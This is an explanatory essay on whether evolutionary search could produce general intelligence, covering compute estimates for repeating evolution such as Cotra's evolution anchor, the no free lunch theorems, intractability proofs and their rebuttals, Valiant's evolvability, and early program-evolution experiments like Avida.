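Engineers can skip the origin of life, but a search that began with the first nervous systems would still have to repeat a great deal of evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computers being fast enough to do this, and several people have tried to estimate the speed required. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers, and is used to measure a total amount of computation. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures a computer's speed. The estimates differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

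### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. Scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution, and to score an animal for intelligence, a computer would plausibly have to simulate its brain. If the ideas that matter for AI lie in nervous systems, an engineer can ignore the bacteria, which leaves far fewer organisms. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today, but only about 10¹⁹ insects, and before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ humans.

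A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons and a honeybee nearly a million, though many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If each of 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. Humans hardly affect the total, since ten million people have fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

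The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, needs 1.2 million, and dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000. A model that treats groups of neurons as units might need 100 to 1,000 times less computation per neuron than the very simple model. The range is therefore about 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOPS per neuron.

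Shulman and Bostrom then imagined fitting a billion years of evolution into one year, so that the computer has to work a billion times faster than nature:

speed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × cost per neuron = 10³⁴ × cost per neuron

At 10¹⁰ FLOPS per neuron, this calculation gives 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, the top of the published range. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, it gives 10³⁴, but the published range starts at 10³¹. That lower figure looks like a mistake, because it would mean simulating each neuron with one operation every 17 minutes, far less than any of the listed models uses.

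The slip affects whether a century of progress would be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as fast. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would just about reach 10³¹ FLOPS but fall a thousandfold short of 10³⁴.

These figures are the speeds needed to finish in one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total computation is between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the simple model of a neuron. Spreading the work over ten years would cut the speed needed by a factor of ten but leave the total unchanged.

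### Counting worms

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, her method treats the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can train a general intelligence, but it isn't obvious what counts as the brain's training. Cotra tried six answers, which she called anchors. One of them, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons.

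Cotra estimated that the first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She assumed that our average ancestor since then was tiny, with a brain like a nematode worm's. If 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, each doing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, together they did 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The number 10²⁵ appears in both estimates, but it means neurons in one and operations per second in the other. We can compare them by using the 302 neurons of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the best-studied nematode:

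| | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ |
| Operations per neuron per second | 1,000 | about 30 |
| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra assumes about 30 times fewer neurons, about 30 times less computation per neuron and a third of the running time, so her total is 3,000 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's. The level of detail at which neurons are simulated matters far more than any of these differences, because it alone can change Shulman and Bostrom's total by ten orders of magnitude. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, their total is only three times Cotra's.

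*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) also argues that evolution did most of the computing behind human intelligence, but gives no total. Its only figure is a ratio of about 10⁹ between the nearly four billion years evolution took and the few years in which a child learns a great deal. This ratio leaves out the huge number of organisms that evolved in parallel. Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32, so her ratio of evolution's computation to a lifetime's is 10¹⁷, a hundred million times Hannun's.

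### Five minutes of evolution

Leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an Epoch AI growth rate of 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

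That is still 13 or 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor and 17 below Shulman and Bostrom's total with simple neurons. By Cotra's estimate, the animals alive at any one time together did that much computing every five minutes.

If training were only as efficient as evolution, a training run that used as much computation as five minutes of evolution should produce something no cleverer than the earliest animals. Cotra made this point about AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft at a very high level. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution. For some abilities, at least, training takes far less computation than evolution did.

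### What engineers could save

Evolution was not selecting for intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. Where most animals die young, learning has little time to become useful. Much of selection also acted on other traits, such as immune systems that had to keep up with parasites. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and populations got stuck with designs that no small change could improve. Cotra adds that population sizes depended on the food supply rather than on what would make the search efficient, and that survival is a noisy test, since a clever animal can die in a flood.

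Engineers also don't have to reinvent the molecules that power cells, because computers run on electricity. Much of the natural selection on Earth may have gone into developing that chemistry, though an estimate based on the number of neurons already excludes most of that selection.

Testing an organism for an hour instead of simulating 30 years of its life would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude, though the saving is smaller for a worm that lives three weeks.

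Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all we know, the total savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce their total with simple neurons to 3 × 10³⁹ FLOP, which is far out of reach. Savings of 25 would reduce it to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one modern AI chip could do in a day. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends mostly on the size of these savings, which nobody knows how to estimate.

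### What the counts leave out

*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) argues that Cotra's estimate is too low, possibly by many orders of magnitude, because a simulation would also have to compute a world for the organisms to evolve in.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of the missing computation, which is what it would take to simulate the environment. Running the hardware for one game of Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and simulating the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹, but the Minecraft figure assumes that the entire population shares one game. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms needed its own, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸.

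Simulating molecules would take even more computation. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes this because DNA is what evolution actually changes. At one operation per atom per second, the simulation would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP, and Ahuja and Schmidt think real molecular simulations would need far more. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism would help, and Bostrom had already suggested in 1997 using a strategic game instead. Robots could evolve in the real world, which would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but they would have to evolve in real time, which might take millions of years.

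The researcher Ege Erdil avoided the question of detail by starting from energy. Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. After large deductions for inefficiency, Erdil arrived at about 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body instead of the physical minimum and got 2 × 10⁴⁰. At that efficiency the whole energy budget would allow more than 10⁴⁶, so they must have made some other large deduction. Both figures limit only what nature can have computed. A simulation could need more because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, it can take more energy to simulate a process than to let it happen.

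All of these estimates cover a single planet, and because of the observation selection effect, we can't tell how many other planets failed to produce intelligence. If evolution produces intelligence on one suitable planet in a million, repeating it would take about a million attempts, which adds six orders of magnitude to the computation required. Erdil's upper estimate for this correction is also six orders of magnitude.

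Cotra knew that her estimate could be too high or too low. She expected engineers to improve on evolution, but she left the figure at 10⁴¹ as what she called a fudge, partly to make up for computation she had omitted, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

### Was evolution brute force?

Plans to simulate evolution without its waste assume that the waste did nothing useful. Evolution varied bodies, senses, patterns of growth and social life as well as the wiring of brains, and each species evolved among others that were also changing. A simulation that used less computation would fix most of this in advance, and might remove the variation that led to intelligence.

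Hannun makes this trade-off more precise by defining an assumption as any design choice that narrows what the simulation can reach. Each assumption saves computation but may exclude the part of the search space that contains intelligence. The mechanisms of evolution have themselves evolved. Sexual reproduction added new ways to combine genes, and because some genes control many others, a single mutation can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. Most evolutionary programs have fixed rules for mutation, reproduction and scoring. Hannun suggests letting these rules evolve too, and starting from something like simple multicellular organisms, which took billions of years to appear but are fairly well understood.

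According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin raised a related problem in a review of Cotra's report. Evolution seems to have searched a much larger space of networks than AI researchers were using in 2020. That space included brains with more complicated connections and brains that rewire themselves during an animal's life.

We know that evolution produced general intelligence at least once, but that doesn't assure us that a simplified search using far less computation would succeed. If an engineer cuts the computation by 15 orders of magnitude, the result is a different process, and the only way to learn whether it works is to try it.

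### A loose upper bound

In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that progress in AI depends on new kinds of algorithm, so nobody can predict when AI will arrive from how much computation evolution used or how much the methods of 2020 would need. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements into questions, would not have become GPT-3 on a faster computer. Shulman replied that software progress in AI has mostly depended on the computing power available, which would make hardware a reasonable guide.

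In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's method but agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* also treats her report as an input to forecasts, not a complete forecast. On this reading, the evolution anchor is only a rough upper limit. Cotra thought it about 90 per cent likely that this much computation or less would be enough with 2020 methods, if researchers had suitable data and environments.

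Even a very high limit is useful to a forecaster, though Yudkowsky was right that such numbers can't be used to date the arrival of AI. If you spread that 90 per cent evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude between AlphaStar and the evolution anchor, each gets 5 per cent. If the limit were 10⁵⁹ FLOP instead, each would get 2.5 per cent. So the limit affects the forecast, but an error of 18 orders of magnitude in the estimate of evolution's computation changes the chance of success at any nearby level only by a factor of two.

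Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks implausibly late, according to a post on Astral Codex Ten. In the post's account, this is mainly because she assumed algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figures suggest 200 per cent. Removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the result, so the evolution anchor was not the cause. (The post gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.) According to the post, Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, but the new paradigm he expected had not arrived by early 2026.

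The systems of 2026 can do many kinds of skilled work, and they were trained with an amount of computation much closer to Cotra's lifetime anchor than to her evolution anchor. She guessed that if a human lifetime was the right comparison, which she doubted, a transformative model would need about 1,000 times a lifetime's computation, or 10²⁷ FLOP. The success of these systems doesn't test her upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP, because language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. Nobody has used close to that much computation on a search that starts without that help, so we still don't know whether it would be enough.

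## Mathematical arguments that search cannot produce general intelligence

Some writers think they can show mathematically that a search for general intelligence would fail, without anyone having to run it. They argue that a search can succeed only with help from someone who already knows what to look for, or that it would take impossibly long. Most of the mathematics is correct, and the disputes are about its assumptions.

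### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied searches guided only by the scores of the candidates already tried. The set of candidates is finite, and a function *f* gives each one a score. At each step, the search chooses a new candidate by a rule that may depend on all the earlier scores. Many kinds of artificial evolution fit this description.

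Let *d* be the list of scores from the first *m* candidates. Then for any two search algorithms, *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where each sum covers every possible function *f*. Averaged over all functions, every algorithm is equally likely to have found a high score after *m* tries. An algorithm that beats random guessing on some functions must do worse than random guessing on the rest. Even a search that always moves towards lower scores is, on average, as good at finding the highest score as one that always climbs.

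We can check this on a small case with three candidates, A, B and C. Each can score 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. The goal is to find a candidate that scores 1. One search tries the candidates in the order A, B, C, and the other in the order A, C, B.

| Scores of A, B, C | Looks needed in order A, B, C | Looks needed in order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | never succeeds | never succeeds |
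| 001 | 3 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 3 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

Each search succeeds on the first look for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, so their average success is the same however many looks we allow. They differ only on 001 and 010, and each is faster on one of them. Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* states the result loosely as follows: if one algorithm beats another on some functions, it loses to it on just as many others.

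The two searches tie because a 0 at A leaves four possible functions, and B scores 1 in two of them, as does C. The first score doesn't help predict the others. But suppose that A, B and C lie in a row and that neighbours tend to have the same score, with at most one change along the row. This rules out 010 and 101. The search that checks A and then B finds a 1 in four of the six remaining functions, while the search that checks A and then C finds one in five. After a 0 at A, B is probably 0 too, so C is the better place to look next.

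The theorem therefore depends on giving every function equal weight. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, illustrates this with two dice. If all 36 results are equally likely, neither die affects the other. Similarly, if all functions are equally likely, each candidate's score is a random draw, unrelated to the scores of similar candidates. Real problems are rarely like this. An engineer who makes a wing slightly longer expects it to fly about as well as before.

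In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready take the theorem to show that a search must exploit knowledge of its particular problem to beat random guessing, not that search is useless. They also found an exception to the theorem. When candidates play against each other to produce a champion, some algorithms do better than others even when averaged over all possible games.

### Inductive bias

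The knowledge that a search or learner uses can be an inductive bias, such as skipping to C after a 0 at A, rather than a list of facts. Every learner needs an inductive bias, because any set of examples is compatible with every possible answer for the cases outside it.

A theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 shows how much a bias can save. It is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Suppose a learner chooses from *H* possible rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that fits all the examples. A standard result is that the rule will have an error rate of at most *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, if the number of examples is at least

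(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*

A learner trying to recognise poisonous mushrooms from 20 yes-or-no features might consider only rules such as "poisonous if the cap is red and the stem has no ring", in which each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. There are 3²⁰ such rules, or about 3.5 billion. By the formula, 500 examples are enough for the learner to be 95 per cent sure of finding a rule that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time.

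A learner with no bias would have to consider every way of dividing the mushrooms into two groups. There are about a million possible combinations of features, so there are about 2 to the power of a million such rules. The formula gives about 14.5 million examples, many times the number of different mushrooms, so the learner would have to see nearly every different mushroom. A bias reduces the number of examples needed only if the right rule is among those the learner considers.

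Engineers can build a bias into a program, as they did with convolutional networks, which made the breakthrough on ImageNet in 2012. These networks apply the same small filter at every position in a photograph, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. A three-by-three-pixel filter has nine adjustable numbers, whereas connecting every pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately to every point of an equally large output would take about 2.5 billion.

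A bias helps only if the data contain a pattern. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on photographs with random labels in place of the correct ones. The networks memorised the training labels, but no method could have predicted the labels of new photographs better than chance. The no free lunch theorem applies to data like these.

Natural selection has biases too. An animal's left and right legs share most of the genes that control their growth, so a mutation that lengthens one usually lengthens the other. Evolution therefore doesn't have to find the right length for each leg separately.

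AI researchers have found many useful biases by trial and error, often without understanding why they work. But choosing a bias is also a kind of search, so someone could object that it needs a bias of its own.

### Active information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, used this objection to argue for intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. Dembski argued in the 2002 book *No Free Lunch* that blind search could never find a complex organism and that, by the theorem, no other search can be expected to do better. He concluded that natural selection could succeed only if someone had matched it to the problem in advance.

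Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later proposed a measure of how much help a search has had. If blind search succeeds with probability *p* and the assisted search with probability *q*, the "active information" is

log₂(*q*/*p*)

bits, so each bit stands for a doubling of the chance of success. For Dawkins's 28-character phrase, a single random guess has a probability of 1/27²⁸. His program is almost certain to succeed, so *q* is about 1 and the active information is 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. If blind search gets as many guesses as Elsberry's version used, which was 10,250, the figure falls to about 120 bits.

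In this example, the information came from the programmer, who typed in the phrase. Dembski and Marks generalize this by considering a search picked at random from a collection whose average chance of success is *p*. At most a fraction *p*/*q* of the collection can have a chance of *q* or more, since otherwise the average would exceed *p*. If the average is 1 in 1,000, for example, at most 1 in 500 of the searches can succeed at least half the time. The probability of picking a search that makes success 500 times as likely is therefore at most 1 in 500. They infer that natural selection cannot create this information, only pass it on, and that it must ultimately come from an intelligent source.

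The fraction is correct, but the inference makes the same assumption as the no free lunch theorem, one level up. Natural processes are not a random sample from a collection that does no better than blind search on average.

Häggström's reply to Dembski's 2002 book also applies to active information. Häggström accepts that blind search is hopeless. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible DNA sequences of the length of the human genome, and Häggström guesses that at most 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would give rise to a complex organism. But natural selection tests sequences very similar to ones that already work, rather than sequences picked at random, and this is a good strategy if similar sequences tend to have similar effects.

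If fitness were random in the way the theorem assumes, changing one letter of a healthy animal's DNA would be as disastrous as replacing all of it with random letters. Each human baby has several dozen new mutations, and most babies are healthy, so the assumption is false for DNA. Ordinary chemistry makes small changes to a molecule likely to have small effects, so no one has to arrange this for each organism. Wolpert also rejected Dembski's argument, in a review whose title describes the book's treatment of the theorems as "written in jello" (listed in the references of Häggström (2007), *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*).

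Lifeless physical processes can also have active information. When rain falls on a valley of a million square metres with a one-square-metre pond at the bottom, about one drop in a million lands directly in the pond, but nearly all the water eventually runs into it. The active information is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, and gravity and the slope of the ground account for all of it. Supporters of design can still ask why the world has regular laws, but natural selection works whatever the answer is.

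Even if the argument were correct, it would be little threat to AI, because engineers are an intelligent source. At most it would undermine evolution as evidence that an unguided search can succeed. Häggström's reply is also limited, because regularities in nature show that some searches beat blind guessing but don't show that a search can reach general intelligence.

### The Ingenia theorem

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues present a proof about AI in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. The engineer has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

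The data are pairs (*s*, *b*), each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. A string of *n* bits describes each situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. Dr Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin *ε*(*n*) must be "non-negligible", which means that for large *n* it is at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If one behaviour in four is human-like, *n* is 100 and *d* is 2, a program that is right 25.01 per cent of the time is good enough. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

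The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to this problem would also solve another problem that is known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive random examples, each consisting of a string *x* of *n* bits and a one-bit label *y*, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts every label correctly.
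- No program of length at most *k* is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*δ*)), where *δ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If *δ* is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, the last term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so every program that short does practically no better than guessing. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that deciding which of the two is true is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

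The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program M produces on new examples. Do this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program is clearly better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, no short program beats chance.
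5. M would therefore provide a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is none, M cannot exist.

The last step relies on the assumption that NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly, even by a computer that uses random numbers. Nobody has proved this, but most computer scientists believe it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys". Such systems may look human-like in casual tests, but as situations become more complex they will make a huge number of errors, which careful testing will expose. Dividing the work would not help, since a fast way to model language, perception and reasoning separately and then combine them would also be a fast way to model the whole mind. Van Rooij and colleagues consider the proof a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's in many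 ways.

### What the proof assumes about the data

In his reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy finds the mistake in step 2. A method that can learn human behaviour may fail on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. If it does, it does not solve the problem that Hirahara proved to be hard, so there is no contradiction.

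The proof reaches its contradiction only by requiring M to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently. Such a method is impossible under the usual assumptions, because a function that scrambles messages can be quick to compute and practically impossible to learn from examples. But this was broadly known from Valiant's work in 1984, and it is not specific to people. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely utter random strings of words.

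Guerzhoy's simplest counterexample is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above the midpoint of the scale. If sorting images this way replaces human behaviour in the proof, every step stays the same, yet almost any learning program can do the task.

As Guerzhoy points out, van Rooij and colleagues' proof is a worst-case result, like Rich and colleagues' proof about explaining minds, so human behaviour could still be an easy case. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by allowing data unlike anything people produce, so their result does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

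One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. A possible example is the complicated procedures, such as encryption, that people can carry out with pen and paper. But these may be easy to learn if the data include the written working. Without it, the task becomes unreasonable, because nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and a machine would not have to do so to count as human-like. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

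Van Rooij and colleagues have partly addressed the point about data. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and a remark by van Rooij on social media suggest that the data aren't completely arbitrary, because some efficient process must generate them. This rules out very little, since an efficient process can also generate encrypted messages or ungrammatical nonsense. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated the intractability claim in an article for psychologists that Radboud University publicised, but did not answer Guerzhoy's objection there.

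Language models are also evidence against applying the theorem to people. When someone writes, the text so far is the situation and the next word is the behaviour. A blind guess from a vocabulary of 50,000 words is right one time in 50,000, and language models do far better. They also tend to predict better when given more of the preceding text, although a longer text means a larger *n*. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem required only a slight improvement on chance, and they applied it to language as well as to the whole mind. This weakens two possible replies, that writing is only part of human behaviour and that the models still make strange mistakes.

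A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and argues that complexity theory sets no practical limits on AI, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions to problems of growing size. This is too strong, because encryption relies on some problems being hard in practice, and no amount of intelligence is likely to make them all easy. But cryptographers need evidence that typical cases are hard, and that kind of evidence is missing for human behaviour.

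### From impossible to unlearnable

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the type of limit they imply. The arguments concern "human-level language generation", which a system might demonstrate by conversing so well that even experts can't tell it from a person.

| Claim about human-level language | Examples |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Lovelace, Penrose |
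| A computer could produce it, but not in a realistic time | Fodor |
| Language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues, LeCun |
| Language models can't represent what it requires | The "stochastic parrots" argument |
| It isn't a matter of computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, on meaning |

The "stochastic parrots" argument compares language models to much simpler programs that predict each word from the last few words. Such a program can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because it uses only a fixed number of symbols at a time. LeCun argues that intelligence requires an internal model of how the world works, and that language models lack one. Since a large enough neural network can represent almost any such model, Guerzhoy treats LeCun's argument as a claim that the network couldn't learn one from text.

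Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments amount to claims about learnability. This result depends partly on interpretation, because Guerzhoy treats any complaint that a model lacks some mechanism as a complaint about learning unless it is clearly about something else. Even so, fewer than half of the case studies fall only in that category.

The translation is still useful, because claims about learnability can be tested. In 2020 Bender and Koller reported that the language model GPT-2 could not sensibly complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained only on text could. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums, so the prediction was wrong. This doesn't refute their separate claim that such a model can't understand what the numbers mean.

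Guerzhoy also thinks that evolution is a problem for people who believe human-level language is intractable. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced beings that use language. If producing them was intractable, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions, contrary to what computer scientists think, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth and we are here to notice only because it did. Guerzhoy prefers the first explanation.

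A less drastic option is to deny that producing speakers was intractable. Natural selection had to solve only one problem, on one planet, rather than every problem of some general type. That problem may have been fairly easy, though we can't be sure because of the observation selection effect.

### What natural selection can learn

In a 2009 paper called *Evolvability*, Valiant asked which abilities natural selection can produce in a realistic time. Valiant treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism receives *n* signals, such as the presence or absence of *n* chemicals, and its genome determines how it responds to every combination *x*. In each case one response is best. If we write the two possible responses as +1 and −1, the performance of an organism with responses *r*(*x*) is

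Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the best response and *D*(*x*) is how often the combination occurs. Performance is 1 if the organism always responds in the best way and −1 if it never does.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and a limited number of experiences gives a rough estimate of each variant's performance. Selection picks a variant clearly better than its parent if there is one, and otherwise one about as good. A class of responses is evolvable if, for every member of the class, this process gets close to the best response while the population, the number of experiences and the number of generations grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

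Selection therefore gets less information than an ordinary learner, which can use the details of each mistake. Valiant proved that everything evolvable in this sense is also learnable from examples, but that some things learnable from examples are not evolvable.

Rules of the form "respond if certain signals are all present" can be evolvable. Suppose the best rule is to respond when signals 1 and 2 are both present, and all combinations of signals are equally common. An organism that always responds is right 25 per cent of the time. One that responds whenever signal 3 is present is right 50 per cent of the time, one that responds whenever signal 1 is present is right 75 per cent of the time, and one that follows the best rule is always right. Adding each relevant signal therefore improves accuracy, and starting with a relevant signal improves it more than starting with an irrelevant one.

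Now suppose that the best rule is to respond when an odd number of signals in some hidden group are present. Any other rule of this type is right exactly half the time, even if its group differs by only one signal, so selection can't favor rules that are closer to the best one. With 100 signals there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, about 10³⁰. But an ordinary learner can find the group from little more than 100 examples, because each example gives an equation and a computer can solve the equations together.

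In 2008 Vitaly Feldman showed that evolvability is equivalent to learning in which the learner finds out only how closely each guess correlates with the right answers. Dawkins's phrase therefore looks like a very favourable case, since every correct letter raises the score. The result also matters to engineers, because gradient descent usually works with averages over many examples. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that a neural network trained by gradient descent made no visible progress on the odd-number problem with about 30 signals.

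This limit probably matters less for general intelligence than it first appears to. People can't spot the hidden group by looking at examples either, but they can learn algebra and use it to find the group. Similarly, natural selection might never find a particular rule directly but still produce an animal that can find it. However, Valiant's model describes organisms whose genomes fix their responses, and nobody has proved that a general capacity to learn is or isn't evolvable in this sense.

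## Experiments that evolve programs from simple beginnings

Mathematicians have not settled whether selection can produce a general capacity to learn, so since the 1950s researchers have tried to find out by running searches on computers. They start with random, empty or very simple programs and observe how these change under selection. The most informative experiments include a comparison, such as blind guessing or the same search with different rewards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether selection caused the result.

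### Two early attempts

In 1958 Richard Friedberg described a procedure for improving a program by trial and error. It tried many programs and, at each position, came to use the instruction that had most often accompanied success. The tasks were as simple as copying a single bit, but on one of them the procedure failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded. By a later estimate, it was about a thousand times slower than trying programs at random.

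However, instructions succeed or fail together. A useful instruction gets no credit if another one ruins the result, so the record for each position contains little information. This problem is much worse for larger tasks. If a task has two parts that would each take 300,000 attempts, and only a complete solution counts, the whole task takes about 90 billion attempts (300,000 × 300,000).

In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared improved versions with machines that kept no scores, and found that grading individual instructions could help. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, Friedberg felt that the first results left him as far from his ultimate goals as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was from discovering radio.

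Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, selected whole machines instead of single instructions. They used finite-state machines, simple devices whose response to a symbol depends on which of a few internal states they are in. A random mutation turned a parent into an offspring, the computer scored both on the data received so far, and the better one became the next parent.

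A 1966 book described machines that evolved to predict the next symbol in a sequence. When the task was to predict whether the next whole number would be prime, the machines ended up answering "not prime" every time. Only 168 of the first 1,000 numbers are prime, so this answer is right for 83 per cent of them.

### Avida and the value of small steps

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested what happens when selection can reward partial progress (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). They used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code, called organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these instructions copied the organism and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors caused roughly one mutation in every four or five births, and each newborn replaced an existing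 organism.

An organism could earn extra processing time by taking in two strings of 32 ones and zeros and performing a logic function on them with every digit correct. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever the strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. All the other functions need combinations of instructions, and EQU needs at least five NANDs. A function that needs *n* NANDs multiplied an organism's processing time by 2ⁿ, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32.

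| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genomes on average (21.5 million different ones) than those rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million). But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, and the EQU-only populations received no reward for getting closer to EQU.

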